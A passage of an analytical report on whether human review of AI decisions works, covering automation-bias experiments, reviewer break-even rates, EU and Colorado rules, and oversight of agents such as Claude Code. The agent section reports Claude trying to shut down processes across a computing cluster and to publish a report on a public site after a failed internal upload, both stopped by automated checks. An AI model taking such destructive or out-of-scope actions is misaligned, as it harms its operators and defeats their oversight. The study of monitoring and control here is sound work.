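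They also had little reason to, because their pay depended on how well the chosen applicant performed in a task or how much money the borrower returned, not on fairness. This may make the experiment more realistic. In follow-up interviews, participants saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines.

### When people do better

In one experiment, 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals looked for torn ligaments in 200 knee MRI scans, once with AI and once without, in random order and with a two-week break in between. With AI, their accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%. Of the 290 mistakes they made with AI, 132 (45.5%) were cases where the clinician was right without AI but wrong when shown the AI's incorrect answer. In interviews, clinicians denied that the AI had misled them.

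The 45.5% is a share of a much smaller total than the roughly 1,020 mistakes the same clinicians made without AI. The AI corrected 833 wrong diagnoses and misled clinicians 132 times.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports an experiment on requests for judgment against defendants who never responded to a lawsuit. People checked whether each request met the legal requirements, with or without an AI assistant. Reviewers with the assistant caught most of its incorrect recommendations, and they gained more from following its correct advice than they lost by accepting the rest. Unaided reviewers did worse than the assistant on every requirement.

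Child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a risk score to help decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. For a time, a technical fault caused some scores to be wrong, and nobody told the screeners about it. In a 2020 study of their real decisions, De-Arteaga and colleagues found that screeners were more likely to depart from the tool when the score they saw was wrong, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval. The screeners could compare the score with details of the call and the family's records.

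In three experiments in the Netherlands, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found that people did not defer to an algorithm more than to a human expert who gave the same advice. In one experiment, members of the public followed advice more readily when it matched an ethnic stereotype, whichever source it came from. This pattern, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call selective adherence, did not appear among 1,345 civil servants, perhaps because the childcare benefits scandal had just made them wary. People may still defer too much to advice of any kind.

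In the largest trial, published in The Lancet in January 2026, Gommers and colleagues studied about 106,000 women who had breast screening in Sweden. Radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% for the usual two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. The AI also sorted the scans by risk, so that most got one reader and the riskiest got two. The trial is strong evidence that AI can help radiologists in real screening, but much weaker evidence on whether radiologists catch the AI's mistakes, because no group of women had their scans read by AI alone.

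Much of this research has the same gap. It compares people's decisions with and without AI, which measures the effect of adding AI. Testing the effect of a mandate, which adds a human reviewer to an AI system, requires comparing the system's decisions with and without the reviewer.

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues covered 106 experiments, all published before mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two would have done alone (recounted in Wilson, Swana and colleagues, *Humanwashing*, 2026). The losses came in tasks where people had to decide something, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. Combining the two helped when the human was better than the AI and hurt when the AI was better. Wilson and colleagues infer that improved models may lead to poorer outcomes. That inference seems too strong, because a better model can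 improve the joint result even if human involvement leaves that result further below what the model would have achieved alone.

Newer experiments have tried using people only where the model is unsure. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered 122 questions on which a model had low confidence, 76 of which it had answered wrongly. Showing people the model's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the latter could be due to chance. Sending people the hard cases uses them where they are most needed, but does not make them good at spotting the model's errors.

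### How many right answers can a reviewer afford to overturn?

In a hypothetical case, a system makes 10,000 decisions and gets 5% of them wrong, which is 500 errors. Reviewers check every decision and correct 40% of the errors, leaving 300. They also overturn 3% of the 9,500 correct decisions, which creates 285 new errors. The total is now 585, which is 85 more than without review.

Let *e* be the system's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that reviewers correct, and *f* the share of right answers they wrongly overturn. Review removes *c* × *e* errors per decision and adds *f* × (1 − *e*). The two are equal when

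*f* = *c* × *e* / (1 − *e*)

In the example this break-even rate is 0.4 × 0.05 / 0.95, or 2.1%. Reviewers who wrongly overturn more than that do net harm.

| System's error rate | Break-even if reviewers catch 40% of errors | Break-even if they catch 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.4% | 8.9% |
| 5% | 2.1% | 4.2% |
| 1% | 0.4% | 0.8% |

As a system gets more accurate, a reviewer can wrongly overturn fewer of its correct answers before review adds more errors than it removes. If the system errs in 1% of cases and the reviewer catches 40% of those errors, the limit is about one correct answer in 250.

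The formula gives all errors equal weight, but they seldom do equal harm. If a wrongful refusal does three times as much harm as a wrongful approval, reviewers who check only refusals can make three times as many wrongful overrides before review does more harm than good. This is one reason to require review only of denials, as Colorado's new health insurance law does.

In the knee experiment, the AI was wrong in 9.1% of readings. Clinicians reached the right answer in about 67% of those, and went wrong in 0.7% of the readings where the AI was right. Together they were 96.4% accurate, while the AI alone would have been 90.9% accurate. The clinicians' review would have added no accuracy if they had gone wrong in 6.7% of the readings where the AI was right.

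The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) describes a 2024 experiment in which physicians read chest X-rays with advice from an AI. When the AI explained its advice by pointing to parts of the image, physicians were right 92.8% of the time if the advice was correct and 23.6% of the time if it was wrong. At those rates, physician review would produce fewer errors than the AI alone only if the AI were wrong in more than about 23% of cases, and few hospitals would want to use an AI with that error rate.

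A mandate can therefore help or harm, depending on who reviews what. The knee clinicians probably succeeded largely because they could already do the job well without AI. Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) reach the conclusion stated in their title, *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*. This is consistent with the fact that ignoring an AI that is usually right can do more harm than trusting it.

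### Which conditions help

*Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems* (2026) surveyed earlier reviews and found that they mostly recommend remedies without evaluating how well they work. Individual experiments give some guidance.

Of the conditions that might help reviewers catch errors, access to independent information, which the Allegheny screeners had, has the best support. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked facts with an AI assistant. When the assistant was wrong, people who saw its verdict, evidence and reasoning did worse than people with no help. Showing only search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust, and showing two opposing verdicts side by side seems to have done the same. Reviewers also have to use the information. *Check the box!*, a 2023 experiment on screening job applicants, found that how intensively people verified the AI's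 output affected the quality of their decisions.

Evidence is mixed on whether reviewers rely less on wrong AI output when they decide before seeing it. Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that making people think first, for instance by committing to an answer, reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, though people disliked the designs that worked best. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a small mammography experiment in which six radiologists read 200 examinations and researchers secretly altered 30% of the AI's recommendations. The AI's advice misled readers in 36.1% of the altered cases when it came first. When it came after their own reading, they dropped a correct answer for the AI's wrong one 33.9% of the time. With six readers, that difference could easily be due to chance. Committing to an answer first still leaves a record of what the reviewer thought,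 which could matter under Colorado's rules on evidence of independent review.

Explanations can help or hurt. In that mammography experiment, both error rates were lower when heatmaps showed which parts of the image had influenced the AI. In the chest X-ray experiment, explanations that pointed to parts of the image made physicians trust the AI faster whether or not it was right. An explanation probably helps when the reviewer can check it against something, and otherwise mainly persuades the reviewer to trust the AI.

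The physicians in Pakistan showed that training alone is not enough, although expertise in the task clearly helps. The evidence on time is thinner. Rastogi and colleagues found in 2022 that people with longer to decide followed an AI's suggestion less closely. More time helps little if reviewers have nothing to check besides the AI's suggestion, but the 1.2 seconds that Cigna's doctors averaged is too short to read a patient's file.

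Another option is to hide the AI's answer when it is likely to mislead. In the knee experiment, this would have cut automation bias by an estimated 41.7%, but the estimate was calculated from existing answers and the approach was not tested on clinicians. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* (2026), a simulation study, suggests that hiding predictions helps when the human is better than the machine and is best avoided when the machine is better.

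### What laboratory tasks leave out

Most participants in these experiments had nothing at stake. Real stakes might make people more careful, or more defensive. For example, a judge who releases a defendant despite a high risk score may attract press coverage if the defendant commits a crime, whereas wrongful detentions are rarely reported. In a randomised trial with real bail decisions in Wisconsin, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues found in 2025 that showing a judge risk scores did not make the decisions more accurate. Decisions based on the scores alone would have been worse than the judge's, which supports keeping the judge.

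Errors are also far more common in the laboratory than at work. Researchers made 30% of suggestions wrong in both mammography experiments, and half of them in the Pakistani trial, because studying rarer errors would require many more participants. A reviewer at work may approve hundreds of correct outputs before meeting a bad one. Months of this could dull a reviewer's attention, as may have happened to the Uber test driver in Tempe, or could teach the reviewer where the system tends to fail. Green cites evidence that judges' use of risk scores shifts over time. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) recommends ways to design experiments that account for such changes.

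Nearly all of this research scores reviewers on accuracy or bias, so it doesn't measure whether a hearing benefits the applicant's dignity. According to research that Green cites, people tend to find decisions by algorithms less fair than decisions by humans, and to find being evaluated by an algorithm dehumanising.

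## Whether human oversight works for AI agents and more capable systems

Most laws on human review assume a system that produces one output about one person, such as a credit score, which a loan officer can compare with the applicant's file. An AI agent carries out a multi-step task by itself, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. Suppose an employer gives an agent 400 job applications and asks for a shortlist of ten. The agent opens the files, looks up former employers, emails some applicants about missing documents and rejects 390 applicants. The recruiter gets ten names and a one-page summary. She can reject the list, but the agent made the decisions that mattered to most applicants before producing it.

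### Whether the AI Act covers agents

The AI Act has no separate category for agents. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the ordinary rules for AI systems apply to them, and the high-risk duties apply only if the agent counts as high-risk. Hiring is on the Act's list of sensitive areas, but a recruiter may be using a general-purpose agent that nobody designed for hiring. The Commission describes its thinking on agents as preliminary.

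The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, would classify many general-purpose agents as high-risk. A system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing promotes them. An employer that turns an agent that is not high-risk into a hiring tool may take on the provider's duties.

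According to Enzai, splitting the work among several agents would not avoid the rules, because under the draft guidelines what matters is the combined result of their linked actions. *Draft guidelines on high-risk AI systems* (2026), by the law firm Cuatrecasas, notes that adding a person would not avoid the rules either.

The guidelines will not bind courts even after the Commission adopts a final version, and the duties for hiring tools do not start until December 2027. Providers also have little official detail to work from. By October 2026, the European standards bodies had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

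### The five abilities in Article 14

Article 14(4) lists what an overseer must be able to do, starting with understanding the system's capacities and limits. The recruiter depends on her supplier for this information, which the supplier may not have. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank's developers and compliance staff on hiring tools that use another company's general-purpose model. They conclude that firms building such tools struggle to get the technical information they need, which can make the tools hard for the deployer to oversee.

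The best evidence on automation bias comes from coding, which is not on the Act's list. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, used to ask for permission before each action by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which a research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

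Anthropic was arguing for removing these prompts. The testers also had no code of their own to lose, so people may be more careful at work. But low stakes alone don't easily explain the decline within sessions, since the stakes were just as low at the start.

Interpreting an agent's output is harder than interpreting a score, because the agent's summary may leave out the step that mattered. If the agent dropped 30 applicants because their attachments would not open, the recruiter might find this in a log, but only if she thought to look. People seem to engage more when they can see an agent's whole plan. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of its requests to take a single action. Some of that gap probably reflects taste, because there is more to disagree with in a plan.

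The recruiter can easily override the shortlist, but she cannot unsend the emails, and she can restore a wrongly dropped applicant only if she knows who it was.

A stop button is easy to build, but it only works if someone presses it in time. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) gives the example of a car that brakes automatically in an emergency. The driver can adjust the system's sensitivity beforehand but cannot correct the braking as it happens. An AI agent can act just as quickly. In one long session at Anthropic, Claude tried to shut down processes across roughly two thousand units of a computing cluster and queued deletions that would have cut off training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs. An automated check stopped it before any person did.

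### Too many actions to check

People who approve an agent's actions one by one soon have too many to check. Anthropic says a developer may face dozens to hundreds of these security decisions a day, usually while trying to do other work.

If an agent asks for approval 300 times a day and a person spends 10 seconds on each request, the reviews take 50 minutes a day. With twenty agents, they take almost 17 hours, more than two full working days. Even with one agent, the reviewer passes the fiftieth request after about eight minutes, and by the fiftieth request Anthropic's testers were missing about 95% of dangerous commands.

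Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. This high rate doesn't by itself show that users review carelessly, because most requests are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* does describe "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Many users respond by no longer requiring approvals. An Anthropic study from February 2026 found that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%, according to Blockchain News. But the experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that they did so especially during complex tasks.

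In legal terms, these users moved from being in the loop to being on the loop. Baum and Laux liken the first role to a gate and the second to a switch. The interruptions suggest that experienced users are still watching, but the study did not measure whether they stop the right actions. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reprints text from the study, notes that manual approval was the default, so part of the change may come from users changing a setting for convenience.

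### Work that is hard to judge or hard to see

Giving reviewers more time per action would not help if they cannot tell good work from bad. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, written for METR, a research group that tests AI models, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that public models now succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. A reviewer with ten minutes to check a 27-hour task has less than 1% of the time it would take to redo it, and about half of the models' work at this level of difficulty is wrong.

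Checking work can take much less time than doing it. METR's 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers, and running a set of tests on a program takes minutes. There is no such test for a shortlist, so the recruiter would have to read many of the applications herself to find out whether the agent chose well.

She may also be better at this than the agent. Models did worse in METR's tests when the task called for judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing whom to hire is arguably closer to those tasks than to coding. If so, human review adds more in the areas the laws cover than the 27-hour figure suggests, though neither test involved decisions about people.

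Time and expertise help only if the overseer can see what the agent is doing. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, written for the UK AI Security Institute, that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

### Asking only about actions that could do serious harm

One response is to stop asking people about harmless steps. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have started in an automatic mode. Software checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. When an action is blocked, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. If only three of each agent's 300 daily actions needed approval, twenty agents would generate 60 requests a day, which one person could review in two hours at two minutes each.

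In Anthropic's experiment, the software blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%). The human testers caught six that it missed, so having them review everything it let through would have raised the total only to 943. Most of the experiments on reviewers don't compare software alone with software plus a human reviewer in this way. Anthropic does not say how many harmless commands the software or the testers blocked, so the break-even calculation cannot be applied to either.

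Results from real use support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval included serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in automatic mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

The main objection is that software now decides what the human overseer sees, and the danger of an action often depends on its context. When an upload to an internal drive failed at Anthropic, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Publishing a file is ordinary, and only the contents and destination would have made this a leak. The software caught the attempt, but it missed 11% of the planted commands. In hiring, perhaps no single step would look dangerous. Dropping an application is easy to reverse for a day or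 two, but someone has to know it happened.

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who runs three or four sessions at once and checks in as needed, but reviews each item himself when the work affects other teams.

### Setting limits beforehand and auditing afterwards

Baum and Laux suggest that limits set in advance may still work for agents that are too fast, too opaque or too numerous for anyone to supervise as they run. For example, an employer using an agent to screen job applications could forbid it to email applicants or to drop an application it cannot open. Each month an auditor could examine a sample of the rejected applications, and the employer could tighten the limits in response.

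Neither measure changes the outcome for a particular applicant. Suppose the agent wrongly rejects 100 of 10,000 applicants and an auditor checks 200 cases at random. The auditor will find about two of the wrongful rejections. That may be enough to reveal a fault in the system, and fixing it would protect later applicants, but the other 98 people still have no interview. Audits therefore complement a right to individual review but cannot replace it.

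People also tend to loosen limits that get in their way. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let it run certain commands without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A legal duty to set limits would have to fall on someone other than the busiest user.

### Giving the reviewer an AI assistant

If people cannot check an agent's work alone, another AI system might help them. Reviewers of default judgments did better with an assistant, as described earlier. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues asked people questions about stories they could not read. Two AI models with access to the text argued for opposing answers and quoted passages in support. People who judged these debates answered correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60%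 for people without help.

This is encouraging evidence that people can, under favourable conditions, judge work by a system that knows more than they do. One of the two answers was always right, and the quotations gave people reliable evidence. The recruiter's question may have no right answer. The earlier fact-checking experiment also showed that an assistant can do harm when it is wrong.

A reviewer who cannot judge the agent may also be unable to judge an AI assistant that helps with the review, and the agent and assistant may make the same mistakes, particularly if they run on the same model. Reviewers may also let AI do the whole review. *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop* (McClune, 2026) cites a report that several contractors who graded AI answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading.

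Colorado's ban on AI assistance in human review prevents this, but it also rules out the kind of help that worked in these experiments. Someone reviewing an applicant's case would have to retrace the agent's work without AI. The ban covers only the review that a person requests after an adverse decision, so a firm could still use AI to monitor its agents before then. A narrower ban might let an AI assistant find documents and point to evidence but not recommend a result.

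### Keeping some decisions for people

A law can also require a person to make certain decisions, such as a dismissal or the refusal of a benefit, even if software would make fewer mistakes. The purpose would be to give people a hearing or to make an official answerable for the result.

The additional mistakes hurt the people whose cases are wrongly decided. Suppose software would wrongly refuse 2% of 10,000 eligible claimants and officials would wrongly refuse 4%. Leaving the decision to officials would give everyone a human decision-maker, but 200 more claimants would go without money they are owed, and many of them would presumably have preferred the software.

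An agency can avoid much of this problem by having software approve claims automatically and an official decide only the cases the software would refuse. The official can then reverse wrongful refusals but cannot add any. However, some people who do not qualify will get the benefit. Colorado's health insurance law has this structure.

Accountability is harder to secure because it depends on whether the official can safely disagree. McClune argues that the AI Act requires a person who can override the system, but that "the systems penalize exactly that person". An official can sign a decision and take the blame for it without really having made it if she risks her job by disagreeing, or if she has about as little time per case as the officers who reportedly checked military targets in Gaza.
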